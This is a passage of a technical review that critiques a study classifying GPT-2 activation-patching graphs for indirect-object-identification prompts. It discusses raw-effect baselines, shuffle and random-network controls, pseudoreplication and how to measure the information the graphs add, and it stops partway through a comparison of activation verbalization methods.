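The following accuracies are for the original comparison of name_swap with abba, using co-influence graphs, 100 prompt pairs per slice and a linear kernel. The last column shows results from a replication on DistilGPT-2.

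| Input to the classifier | Numbers, GPT-2 small | Accuracy, GPT-2 small | Accuracy, DistilGPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw patch effects | 120 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Top-node identity | – | 0.992 | – |
| Edge slots, signed | 14,280 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Edge slots, binary | 14,280 | 0.990 | 0.984 |
| Edge slots, weighted | 14,280 | 0.969 | – |
| Hashed edge slots, signed | 1,024 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Hashed edge slots, weighted | 1,024 | 0.964 | – |
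| Weisfeiler–Lehman subtrees | about 18,500 | 0.912 | 0.688 |
| Coarse counts | about 107 | 0.755 | 0.911 |
| Graphlets | 38 | 0.760 | 0.672 |
| Spectral features | 96 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Learned graph encoder | 32 | 0.609 | 0.609 |

Hashed edge slots assign each of the 14,280 slots to one of 1,024 cells and sum the values in each cell. The learned encoder is a small two-layer graph neural network trained to represent each graph as 32 numbers.

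Raw patch effects separate the slices perfectly, so no graph feature could improve on them. In GPT-2 small, signed edge slots also separate the slices perfectly, but they use 119 times as many numbers. Weisfeiler–Lehman features use even more numbers and do worse. All the graph features with fewer than 120 numbers score 0.760 or below.

The graphs still contained the signal, since the signed edge slots came from the same graphs and scored 1.000. The low-scoring features failed to exploit the structure. For the learned encoder, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri attribute this to the small number of training graphs. Brain-imaging research, which builds graphs from correlations between the activity of brain regions, suggests another possible cause. In *Rethinking Functional Brain Connectome Analysis*, Han, Su and colleagues (2025) varied how many edges their graph networks could use. Most networks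 became less accurate as the number of edges grew, because repeatedly mixing each node with its neighbours made the nodes more alike. The encoder for patch-effect graphs may have had the same problem, which one could test by retraining it without edges.

In DistilGPT-2, raw effects and signed edge slots again reached 1.000, while the Weisfeiler–Lehman score fell by 22 points. The replication helps rank the features but adds little evidence that graphs are needed. DistilGPT-2 was trained to imitate GPT-2, so the two models are not independent, and name counts in the prompts can separate these two slices whichever model is used.

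### What "compression" could mean

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri describe their graphs as a compressed form of the patching signal. Whether this is true depends on what one measures.

The table shows no compression, if compression means matching the raw baseline's accuracy with fewer input numbers. In the paper's plot of accuracy against dimension for its graph features, edge slots do best. Adding the raw baseline to that plot would change the conclusion, because the baseline is at least as accurate as every kind of edge slot and has far fewer dimensions.

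Hashed edge slots compress the full table of 12,000 numbers (100 prompt pairs by 120 nodes), but so do the 120 average effects.

The graph and the raw effects are closer in storage size. A graph has at most 585 edges, so most edge slots are empty. With an efficient code, it takes about 3,000 bits to record which five later nodes each node points to and the sign of each edge. The 120 raw effects take 3,840 bits at 32-bit precision and 1,920 bits at 16-bit precision, so which is smaller depends on how much precision the raw classifier needs.

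The case for compression could also improve in larger models. The number of raw effects grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and the number of full edge slots grows with the square of the number of nodes, but hashed edge slots stay at 1,024 numbers, spectral features at 96 and graphlets at 38. A model with 48 layers and 30 token positions would have 1,440 residual-stream nodes, more than the 1,024 hashed edge slots. But this benefit doesn't require a graph, because one could also hash the raw effects or keep only the 100 most useful nodes. A fair test would shrink both kinds of input to the same size and compare the resulting accuracy.

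Small graph features sometimes do well. With 500 prompt pairs per slice, graphlets reached 0.995 and coarse counts 0.974, but that run used a single seed and had no reported raw baseline at that sample size. On the surface-balanced pair, graphlets and spectral features both reached 1.000 with only 100 prompt pairs. In that case 38 numbers matched 120, so the graphlets were a compression in the first sense. The next check is whether a single number would have been enough.

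### The balanced pair and the four-slice suites

The surface cues scored close to chance on abba against second_subject_swap, while raw effects, Weisfeiler–Lehman features and signed edge slots all scored 1.000. This is better evidence that the patch effects contain information that the six cues don't, but it cannot show that the graph adds anything to the patch effects.

Changing how the edges are defined also produced no advantage. With partial-correlation graphs, signed edge slots scored 0.990 on the original pair and 1.000 on the balanced pair, while Weisfeiler–Lehman features dropped to 0.552 and 0.917, respectively. Removing the linear effects of other nodes made the Weisfeiler–Lehman features worse on both pairs, although in principle it should give cleaner edges.

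The two researchers also ran two tests with four slices, where chance is 0.25. Both tests include abba and two slices from an induction task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence of tokens. The fourth slice is second_subject_swap in the first test. In the second, it is a slice from the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years with a later year.

| Input | Two task families | Three task families |
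|---|---|---|
| Surface cues | 0.500 | 0.763 |
| Raw patch effects | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Weisfeiler–Lehman subtrees | 0.708 | 0.594 |
| Edge slots, signed | 0.750 | 0.729 |
| Edge slots, weighted | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The surface-cue scores match what a classifier would get if it recognised the task from its vocabulary but had to guess between slices of the same task. The first suite has two tasks with two slices each, so the classifier would get half the answers right. In the second suite, it would always identify the IOI and greater-than slices and guess between the two induction slices, which gives 0.75.

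A similar explanation would fit the patch effects. If raw effects and edge slots can tell the two IOI slices apart, as they did in the balanced pair, but not the two induction slices, they should score around 0.75 in both suites. A table of which slices the classifier confused would show whether this is right. If it is, the second suite contains no evidence of anything beyond recognising the task, which is easy to do from the text.

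Neither suite shows an advantage for graphs over raw effects. The test sets seem to have differed here too, since three runs with 32 test graphs each can't average 0.758. The raw baseline may again have classified single prompt pairs, and averaging its inputs over the same samples as the graphs might improve its score.

### Could one magnitude separate the balanced pair?

The balanced prompts have the same name counts, but their patch effects differ greatly in size. The largest averages in the heatmaps are about 5.5 logits for abba and 1.25 for second_subject_swap. For name_swap, it is 3.23. A classifier might therefore need only one number, such as the average absolute effect over all nodes, to separate the balanced slices. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri do not test this, and the heatmaps can't settle it because they show only averages, not how much individual pairs vary.

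If one magnitude were enough, the raw baseline's perfect score would reveal little about which parts of GPT-2 handle the two corruptions. It might show only that swapping three names disturbs the output more than swapping one.

The graphs could not have used this difference directly, because multiplying every effect in a slice by four leaves the correlations, and so the edges, unchanged. The raw classifier may have relied on the size of the effects, and the graph classifier on how they vary together or on the block of zeros before the first changed token. Equal accuracies therefore do not show that the graph preserved the information that the raw classifier used.

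Brain-decoding studies face a similar problem. According to *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists*, decoding analyses typically remove differences in overall magnitude between conditions, so that success depends on the pattern of activity. For patch effects, two additional runs would separate magnitude from pattern. One trains a classifier on the average absolute effect alone. The other divides each list of 120 effects by its Euclidean norm, √(E₁² + … + E₁₂₀²), and trains the raw baseline on the result. Restricting both runs to token positions after the first changed token in either slice would also remove the zeros.

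Another option is to match examples on the nuisance variable. Von Moos and colleagues did this when they tested whether structure alone reveals which dataset a molecule comes from. They sampled only sets of graphs that agreed in their number of nodes, number of edges and second degree moment (a measure of how unevenly the edges are distributed). Their classifiers still told pairs of datasets apart with accuracies between 0.579 and 0.887, so those three quantities could not explain the result. Matching is harder for the balanced IOI pair because the scales of the two slices differ by a factor of more than four. Few samples from the two slices may have similar magnitudes, so rescaling is more practical.

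### Giving the raw baseline covariation

A list of average effects has the opposite weakness. It leaves out how effects vary together, which is the information a co-influence graph is built from. Suppose two slices each contain two prompt pairs, with these effects at nodes u and v:

| Slice | First prompt pair (u, v) | Second prompt pair (u, v) | Average (u, v) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
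| A | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| B | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | −1 |

A classifier trained on the averages can only guess the slice, while a signed edge between u and v identifies it every time. But the average product of the two effects, which is 5 in slice A and 3 in slice B, is enough to distinguish the slices, so the edge's success does not show that the graph reveals anything about the model's organisation.

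A full raw baseline should therefore include second moments, the average products of every pair of effects. For a sample of n prompt pairs, with E_u,i the effect of node u in pair i, these are

m_u = (1/n) Σ_i E_u,i and S_uv = (1/n) Σ_i E_u,i · E_v,i

The covariance of u and v is S_uv − m_u · m_v, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation. With 120 nodes there are 120 averages and 7,260 distinct products, counting each node's product with itself, so the baseline has 7,380 inputs. If the classifier works on single prompt pairs instead, a quadratic kernel lets it use products of effects.

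This baseline is close to what the edge slots already contain. Edges run only from earlier nodes to later ones, which leaves 7,140 usable slots, one for each pair of nodes. A weighted edge-slot vector is therefore the list of pairwise correlations with most entries set to zero, and classifying it is very similar to ordinary classification on a correlation matrix.

Brain imaging provides a direct precedent. *Functional connectomes of neural networks* (2024) applies the method of correlating brain regions to the outputs of artificial neurons, and co-influence graphs correlate patch effects in the same way. In brain imaging, Han and colleagues compared graph networks with simpler models that take the correlations as a flat list of features. They used four datasets, with tasks that included recognising autism and predicting fluid intelligence scores. Logistic regression and other simple models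 often matched or beat the graph networks, and none of the graph networks was significantly better than the best simple model.

The largest of those datasets covers over 7,000 people. A patching study with 100 prompt pairs per slice estimates its correlations far less precisely, so the raw baseline needs a penalty on large weights, tuned on the training data. The same noise affects the graph's edges, and pruning may help because it discards weak, unreliable correlations. That would be a real benefit of the graph, and a comparison with the full list of second moments could detect it.

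A series of increasingly rich inputs makes it possible to trace a gain to its source:

| Input | Numbers, GPT-2 small | What an improvement over the previous row would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute effect | 1 | – |
| Average effect per node | 120 | The location or sign of the effects helps |
| Averages and second moments | 7,380 | Covariation between nodes helps |
| Edge slots | 14,280 | Pruning makes the covariation easier to use |
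| Subtrees, graphlets or spectral features | 38 to about 18,500 | The way edges combine helps |

Only the last two rows test the graph itself. In the published comparisons, the 120 raw effects already reach 1.000 on both IOI pairs, so the later rows cannot improve on them. On the four-slice suites, the raw effects fall short of 1.000, but the graph features do not improve on them.

### Are the edges easier to audit?

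Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri acknowledge that raw effects are a strong baseline, but reply that the graphs organise the patching signal and let a researcher audit it edge by edge. A classifier trained on raw effects assigns a weight to each node, while an edge identifies two places in the model that a researcher can then patch together. The reply is reasonable, because a graph could help a person inspect a model without making any classifier more accurate. Classification accuracy therefore can't support the reply, and the benefit to the person inspecting the model has to be measured separately.

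One way to test what a graph's structure adds is to count how many worthwhile experiments it suggests. Patching every pair of nodes takes a lot of compute, so a good graph should identify the pairs most worth testing. The two researchers took the top 50 edges from each type of graph and measured, on held-out prompts, how strongly patching the first node influenced the second node's activation. The average influence was 0.373 for co-influence edges and 0.305 for partial-correlation edges, compared with 0.122 for random edges and 0.102 for low-ranked ones.

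The graph does better than chance, but the raw table can also produce a shortlist, for example by multiplying the absolute average effects of two nodes and choosing the 50 pairs with the largest products. If those pairs had an average influence of about 0.37, the correlations would have added nothing to the search. The shortlists should also contain similar mixtures of layers and positions. The residual stream carries its contents from each layer to the next, so patching the final token at layer 9 is bound to influence the final token at layer 10. In a smaller check of ten edges, the top ones were concentrated at the final token in layers 9 to 11.

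An auditable edge should also have a stable meaning. Keeping five edges per node makes this harder, because an edge can disappear when another edge from the same node becomes stronger, even if its own correlation is unchanged. *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders* describes a related effect. With a fixed cutoff on correlation strength, patients and controls showed no reliable difference in the number of connections at certain nodes. When the analysis instead required both groups to have the same average number of connections, patients appeared to have fewer at those nodes. Anyone auditing a missing edge should look up the original correlation in both slices and check how often the edge appears across bootstrap samples and prompt templates.

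Even a stable edge may be only one of many that could support the same prediction. *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* ranks brain connections by their usefulness for prediction and divides them into ten groups. Models trained on low-ranked groups remained considerably predictive, so an interpretation based only on the top connections could omit much of the relevant network. With partial correlations, performance fell more steadily from one group to the next. The same test would be easy to run on patch-effect graphs by removing the top edges, retraining the classifier and checking whether accuracy falls. If it stays at 1.000, the removed edges were not needed to distinguish the slices.

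The claim that graphs organise the signal should be tested by comparing them with something already known. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds a graph of features found inside a language model and checks whether its layout recovers the chapters of a biology textbook. The chapter labels were not targets for the layout or clustering, although chapter statistics influenced which features were kept. For IOI, the circuit of 26 attention heads found by Wang and colleagues could serve as the reference. This would require graphs whose nodes are attention heads, since the published graphs contain only residual-stream positions. The graph would also have to recover more than the raw table does. Heatmaps of average effects already place most of the signal in layers 5 to 10, so a useful graph should identify something finer, such as which heads pass information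 to which.

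## Shuffle controls, sample size and the measurement of added information

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri compared their graphs with the two baselines and also ran shuffle controls, in which they randomised one part of a graph's structure, kept the rest and ran the classifier again. The usual reasoning is that if accuracy drops, the classifier depended on the randomised part.

### Shuffling edges and weights

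Using weighted edge slots, their classifier separates name_swap from abba with an accuracy of 0.969. The edge shuffle, which gives every edge a random new target but keeps the same set of weights, lowers accuracy to 0.505. The weight shuffle, which leaves every edge in place but permutes the weights among the edges, lowers it to 0.519. The two researchers conclude that the classifier depends on what each edge slot contains, and that overall statistics such as the average weight are not enough.

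Binary edge slots, which ignore the weights, score 0.990. A weight shuffle doesn't move any edges, so the binary slots would still score 0.990 on the shuffled graphs. The shuffled graphs therefore contained nearly all the information needed to tell the slices apart, but the weighted classifier failed to use it. The weight shuffle result therefore doesn't show that the weights carried the signal.

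Random signs could explain the failure. Suppose an edge with a weight of 0.9 appears in every graph of one slice and in no graph of the other. After the shuffle, its slot holds a random weight from the same graph, perhaps 0.9 half the time and −0.9 the other half. The average is zero, the same as for an empty slot, so a linear classifier can't use the edge, even though the absolute value of the weight would still identify the slice every time.

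The four-slice suites show that a weight shuffle can leave much of the signal in place. Chance accuracy was 0.25, and the intact weighted slots scored 0.750 in both suites. After the weight shuffle, accuracy was 0.549 in the suite with IOI and induction slices and 0.472 in the suite that adds the greater-than task, so the shuffled graphs kept about 60% and 44% of the margin over chance. The edge shuffle reduced accuracy to about 0.25 in both suites.

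Leaving the graphs intact and changing the features tests more directly whether the weights matter. Out of 192 test graphs over three runs, the classifier made two errors with binary slots, none with signed slots and six with weighted slots. The sizes of the weights therefore did not help on this benchmark.

Other shuffles test other parts of the structure:

| What to shuffle | What changes | What stays the same |
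|---|---|---|
| Edge targets | Where each edge points | The set of weights |
| Weights | Which edge has which weight | The position of every edge |
| Signs | Which edges are negative | Positions and absolute weights |
| Edges, with node degrees fixed | Which nodes an edge joins | Each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges |
| Patch effects within each node's column | Which effects occur together | Each node's average effect and spread |

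The control in the last row is the most useful for co-influence graphs. It shuffles each column of the patch-effect tensor separately, within the training and test sets, before building the graphs. This removes the correlations between nodes, apart from chance correlations that are typically around 0.1 with 75 prompt pairs. If the new graphs still separate the slices, the classifier does not need covariation. The block of zeros before the first changed token would survive, because shuffling a column of zeros does nothing. This control would show whether those zeros, which reflect where the prompts first differ, are enough to identify the slice.

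Accuracy can also be a misleading score for a shuffled run. On the surface-balanced pair, the edge shuffle gave exactly 0.500 in all three runs. A classifier that guessed randomly on 64 graphs would get exactly half of them right only about 10% of the time, and would do so in all three runs about once in a thousand. More likely, every graph's score fell on the same side of the boundary, so the classifier assigned them all to the same slice. Its accuracy would then be 0.500 even if it gave consistently higher scores to the abba graphs. Reporting the AUC as well would reveal any such signal.

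### Label shuffles and control tasks

Shuffling the labels checks the whole procedure for leaks. If a classifier trained on random labels still beats chance on the test set, test data has probably leaked into training. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, used this control on probes that use a model's hidden states to predict where a statement belongs in a proof's dependency graph. With shuffled labels, the probes' performance collapsed almost completely.

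The collapse under random labels can't rule out a shortcut, because random labels break the link with superficial cues as well as with the proof. Zhong and colleagues therefore added a bag-of-words baseline and a second baseline in which the model saw each statement without the surrounding facts and rules. The isolated statements kept a little of the signal, but both baselines did much worse than the full method.

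A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with probes that predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label, so every "dog" might be labelled an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

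| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer is much better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second.

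Low selectivity can result from the hidden states rather than the probe, because hidden states that clearly identify each word make the control task easier for any probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on a control task for a probe that had appeared highly selective in other tests. The paper questions the assumption that random labels make the control score depend only on the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

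What a control randomises should match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning lead to success when patched. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control gives each position a fixed random label, which tests how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

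For patch-effect graphs, a similar control would keep the corruption fixed and randomly assign half of the abba templates to one artificial slice and half to another. If the classifier separates these slices as easily as it separates two real corruptions, an accuracy of 1.000 is weak evidence about the corruptions, since almost any difference between two batches of prompts would produce it. Splitting the prompt pairs of a single slice completely at random should instead give chance accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes the same kind of check, comparing two samples from one model, where the true difference is zero.

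### Randomly initialised networks

If an analysis gives the same result for a network with random weights, the result does not depend on anything the model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then writes an explanation for each feature, and a score measures how well the explanation predicts where the feature is active.

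One study compared trained Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with several random versions of each. One version had weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another randomised everything except the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the tokens). A third was the model before training. In many settings, the features of random models received explanation scores about as high as those of trained models, especially for the larger models. The scores did not reflect that features became less tied to single tokens in the later layers of trained models, which did not happen in the random ones.

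Another control is to randomise the method and keep the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoders at or near their random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. The equivalent for patch-effect graphs would be to keep five randomly chosen edges per node instead of the five strongest, using the same random choice in every graph. If accuracy stayed the same, choosing the strongest edges would add nothing to the classification.

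*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. In the paper's example, the activations of a BERT language model with random weights predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. Beating chance is therefore too weak a test, and the paper recommends comparing the trained network with many random ones. With B random networks or B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 are enough to get below 0.05.

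Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri do not report results for a random GPT-2. With 12,000 patched runs per slice, 20 random networks and two slices would take 480,000 runs on short prompts, which is manageable for such a small model. Two patterns would be bound to survive: the zeros before the first changed token, and the complete recovery of the logit gap at the final position after the last layer. If raw effects and edge slots still reached 1.000, the original accuracy would not be evidence of a learned circuit. (Studies that remove a circuit from a model use a related control, removing random sets of components.)

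### Counting independent units

The 64 test graphs are not independent samples, because the 32 graphs for each slice are resampled from one pool of prompt pairs. Each graph uses about 53% of the pool, so any two graphs for the same slice share about half of their prompt pairs. Drawing more graphs from the same pool would add no new measurements.

Treating such observations as independent is usually called pseudoreplication (*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, 2026). The paper's default remedy is to reduce each independent run to one number and calculate statistics from those numbers. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example from DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 when they were grouped by passage. In one measurement in *Emergent Misalignment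 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

A common approximation for the loss is the design effect. If observations come in groups of size m, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to prompts generated from templates. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of prompts.

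For a claim about tasks, the 32 graphs of a slice are completely redundant, because they share one task and one corruption. Setting ρ to 1 gives 64 / 32 = 2. The right number therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Independent unit | Number in the main GPT-2 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| The result holds for new prompts from these two slices | Prompt pair | 100 per slice in each run |
| It holds for new sentence patterns | Template | Not stated |
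| It holds for other tasks or corruptions | Slice | 2 |
| It holds for other language models | Separately trained model | 1 |

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri acknowledge that their accuracies measure how well the two slices can be distinguished, not generalisation across circuits.

The standard deviations come from three random seeds. Each seed generates new prompts for the same slices, so the spread measures how much accuracy depends on the choice of prompts, not how much it would vary between tasks. A result of 1.000 ± 0.000 is good evidence that the same two slices would be separable with another set of prompts, but it doesn't show whether a third slice would be.

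The surface-cue classifier scored 0.550 ± 0.089 on the balanced pair, which is consistent with 66 correct answers out of 120, with 40 test prompts per seed. The independent units here are probably single prompt pairs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.64. If the true accuracy were 0.64, averaging a normally distributed cue over 50 prompts would raise it to about 0.99. The near-chance score therefore doesn't rule out that the six cues would separate the balanced slices almost perfectly if they were averaged in the same way as the patch effects.

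A permutation test of whether graphs reveal which of two families a task belongs to, such as IOI or induction, needs at least four slices per family to produce a p-value below 0.05. The test assigns whole slices to the two families at random and checks how often the random division works as well as the real one. With two slices per family, as in the IOI/induction suite, there are only three ways to divide the four slices into pairs, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/3. Three slices per family give ten divisions, and four give 35.

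### When two classifiers both score 1.000

Raw patch effects and signed edge slots both score 1.000 on the two IOI pairs. One classifier can outperform another on the same test graphs only if it gets some graphs right that the other gets wrong. There are no such graphs when both classifiers are perfect, so the tie does not show that raw patch effects and signed edge slots are equally good.

Small differences near the maximum are almost as uninformative. Binary edge slots scored 0.990 and signed edge slots 1.000, a difference of two graphs out of 192. If the graphs were independent, an exact two-sided test on two disagreements, both in favour of the same classifier, would give p = 0.5. It would take six such disagreements to bring p below 0.05. Even six would not be convincing here, because the graphs are resampled from a few pools and so are not independent.

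Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reporting three numbers with every probe score. The floor is how well a simple baseline predicts the target. The ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input. The headroom is the difference between them, the range in which the probe could show something new. For name_swap against abba, the surface cues already reach 1.000, so there is no headroom. The balanced pair has headroom of 0.450 above the surface cues, but none above the raw patch effects.

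The usual solution is to make the task harder until the baseline makes mistakes. Each graph could summarise ten prompt pairs instead of 75, or the benchmark could include several corruptions that change the same number of names. A researcher could then plot accuracy against the number of prompt pairs for both classifiers. If the graph classifier reached 95% accuracy with 20 pairs and the raw-effects classifier reached it with 40, the graph would have an advantage that a comparison at 75 pairs would miss.

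Another solution is to score the classifiers' probabilities instead of their decisions, because two classifiers with perfect accuracy can still differ in confidence. A support vector machine does not output probabilities, so this requires calibration on the training data. Scoring probabilities also works better on harder tasks, because small differences in confidence on a very easy task may reflect little more than the penalty on large weights.

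### Measuring what the structure adds

Comparing the baseline's score with the graph's score has another problem. The graph could be worse than the baseline on its own and still contain something useful that the baseline lacks. What matters is how much the graph improves a classifier that already has the baseline's input:

added information = L(B) − L(B, S)

Here B is the baseline's input, S is the structured features, and L is the average surprise (−log₂ of the correct slice's probability) on test examples, in bits.

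*Conditional probing* extends the idea of usable information from one input to several. One classifier gets the baseline with zeros in place of the features under study, and another gets both the baseline and the features. When the researchers subtracted the word embeddings' score from the score of each ELMo layer, the second layer appeared to have 0.04 bits less usable part-of-speech information than the first (0.16 against 0.20). When they gave the word embeddings to both classifiers, the gap shrank to 0.02 bits. Part of the apparent loss was information about the word itself, which the embeddings could supply.

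The invented example below has four test samples. The first three columns of numbers show the probability that each classifier assigns to the correct slice.

| Sample (invented data) | Raw effects | Graph features | Both | Surprise, raw effects | Surprise, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
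| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.32 | 0.51 |
| Average | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.29 |

The graph features alone have an average surprise of 0.71 bits, slightly worse than the 0.66 bits for the raw effects alone. But adding them to the raw effects lowers the average surprise to 0.29 bits, a gain of 0.37 bits, because they help with exactly the samples that the raw effects get wrong. If the graph features instead gave the same probabilities as the raw effects on every sample, and the combined classifier did no better, they would add no information, even though their own average surprise would improve to 0.66 bits.

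Because the graph is computed from the patch-effect tensor, a gain over the full tensor can only mean that the graph makes some information easier for the chosen type of classifier to use. The gain also depends on what the baseline includes, so it is worth reporting separately against the 120 average effects and against the baseline with second moments.

In practice, the estimate of added information can be negative because 14,280 edge slots make overfitting easier. Separate penalties for the baseline's weights and the graph's weights reduce the problem. Another option is to train the two classifiers separately and combine their outputs with a third, which has only two inputs. The third classifier must train on the first two classifiers' predictions for examples they did not train on, or it will give more weight to whichever overfits more.

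The gain also depends on the headroom, which is how much the baseline could be improved. In one of Garg's experiments, a small transformer had to estimate an average from several noisy studies. When the studies became noisier, the gain from adding its hidden states to a simple baseline fell from 0.58 to 0.31 (in units of explained variance). The headroom also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, and the hidden states still recovered 95% of it, so the smaller gain doesn't show that they had become less informative. Researchers who compare the gain from graph features across tasks or models should report the headroom as well.

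### Testing the gain across templates and tasks

The next step is to measure the gain on several independent units. For templates, this can be done by leaving out each template in turn, training both classifiers on the others, and calculating the gain on the template left out. Every template needs prompts for both corruptions so that the labels still apply.

Tasks need a different design, because a classifier trained to recognise particular slices cannot recognise a slice that was absent from its training data. One option is to collect many tasks, each with its own pair of balanced corruptions, and measure the gain separately within each task. Another is to use a label that applies across tasks, such as whether the corruption reorders words or replaces one, and hold out whole tasks from training. The second option is the stronger test because the same graph features must work in tasks that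 were not used in training.

Both designs give one gain per unit, and the test should use these paired differences. Some templates are harder than others for every classifier, and subtracting the two losses within each template removes that shared difficulty. Miller explains that the difference becomes more precise as the correlation between the two scores increases. If the losses have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, pairing reduces the variance of the difference to a tenth of its unpaired value. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller in controlled experiments.

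Suppose eight templates give gains of 0.03, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01, −0.01, 0.04, 0.00 and 0.02 bits (again, invented numbers). The average is 0.015 and its standard error is

√(Σ(d − 0.015)² / (8 × 7)) = 0.0087

where d stands for each gain in turn. With a t-distribution for eight values, the 95% interval runs from −0.005 to 0.035 bits, so the graph has no clear benefit. The interval is somewhat optimistic, because any two of the eight training sets share most of their templates.

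*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, warns that standard errors for grouped data tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal false positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. A simple alternative is to flip the signs of the gains in every possible combination and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five templates, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so this test needs at least six to reach significance at the 5% level.

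### Showing that the structure adds nothing

A non-significant result does not show that the graph adds nothing. The first four gains from the example would also give a non-significant result, but mostly because four templates are too few to detect a small gain. To show that the graph adds nothing, researchers should first choose an equivalence margin, the largest gain that would be too small to matter, and then show that the true gain lies within it.

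The standard procedure checks whether a 90% interval lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. With eight templates, the interval is −0.001 to 0.031 bits, which is within a margin of 0.05 bits. With four, it is −0.018 to 0.053, which extends past that margin. Even the eight-template interval would fail with a margin of 0.02, so the margin has to be fixed before anyone looks at the results. One reasonable way to choose it is to estimate how many extra prompt pairs would give the raw baseline an improvement equal to the margin, and consider whether anyone would build a graph to save that many.

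It also helps to run a positive control, which checks that the procedure can detect a benefit when there is one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapts a method that combines equivalence bounds with positive controls. Here, one could add an artificial feature that matches the correct slice 70% of the time. This feature adds about 0.12 bits to a baseline that has no information about the slice, and the analysis should detect that gain.

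An equivalence test means little unless the baseline leaves room for improvement, because the added information cannot exceed the baseline's loss. If the raw effects predict every slice with near certainty, their loss is close to zero, and even good features will pass the test as adding nothing. The two IOI pairs are probably too easy for such a test. In the four-slice suites, the raw effects leave room for improvement at 0.758, but four slices are too few to support a conclusion about tasks in either direction.

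## What the baselines have shown for other interpretability methods

Researchers have compared other interpretability methods with similar baselines, mostly using larger models and harder labels than the IOI pairs. Text-only baselines undermined some of the resulting claims but not others.

### Describing activations in words

Some methods use one language model to describe the activations of another. For example, a researcher runs the target model on a text that mentions the United States, copies its activations into a second model (the verbalizer) and asks the verbalizer for the country's currency. An answer of "dollar" doesn't show that the target's activations contained the currency, because the verbalizer may have extracted only the country from them and supplied the currency from its own weights.

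*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) tested two of these methods. Patchscopes copies the activation of a single token and needs no training. LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning) copies the activations of every token at one layer into a verbalizer fine-tuned to answer questions about them. The verbalizer was the same kind of model as the target. The questions came from six categories, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. The prompt-only baseline gave the same model the original text and the question, but no activations.

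| Method | Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | Activations of all tokens | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | Activation of one token | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Zero-shot baseline | Text | 0.64 | 0.68 |

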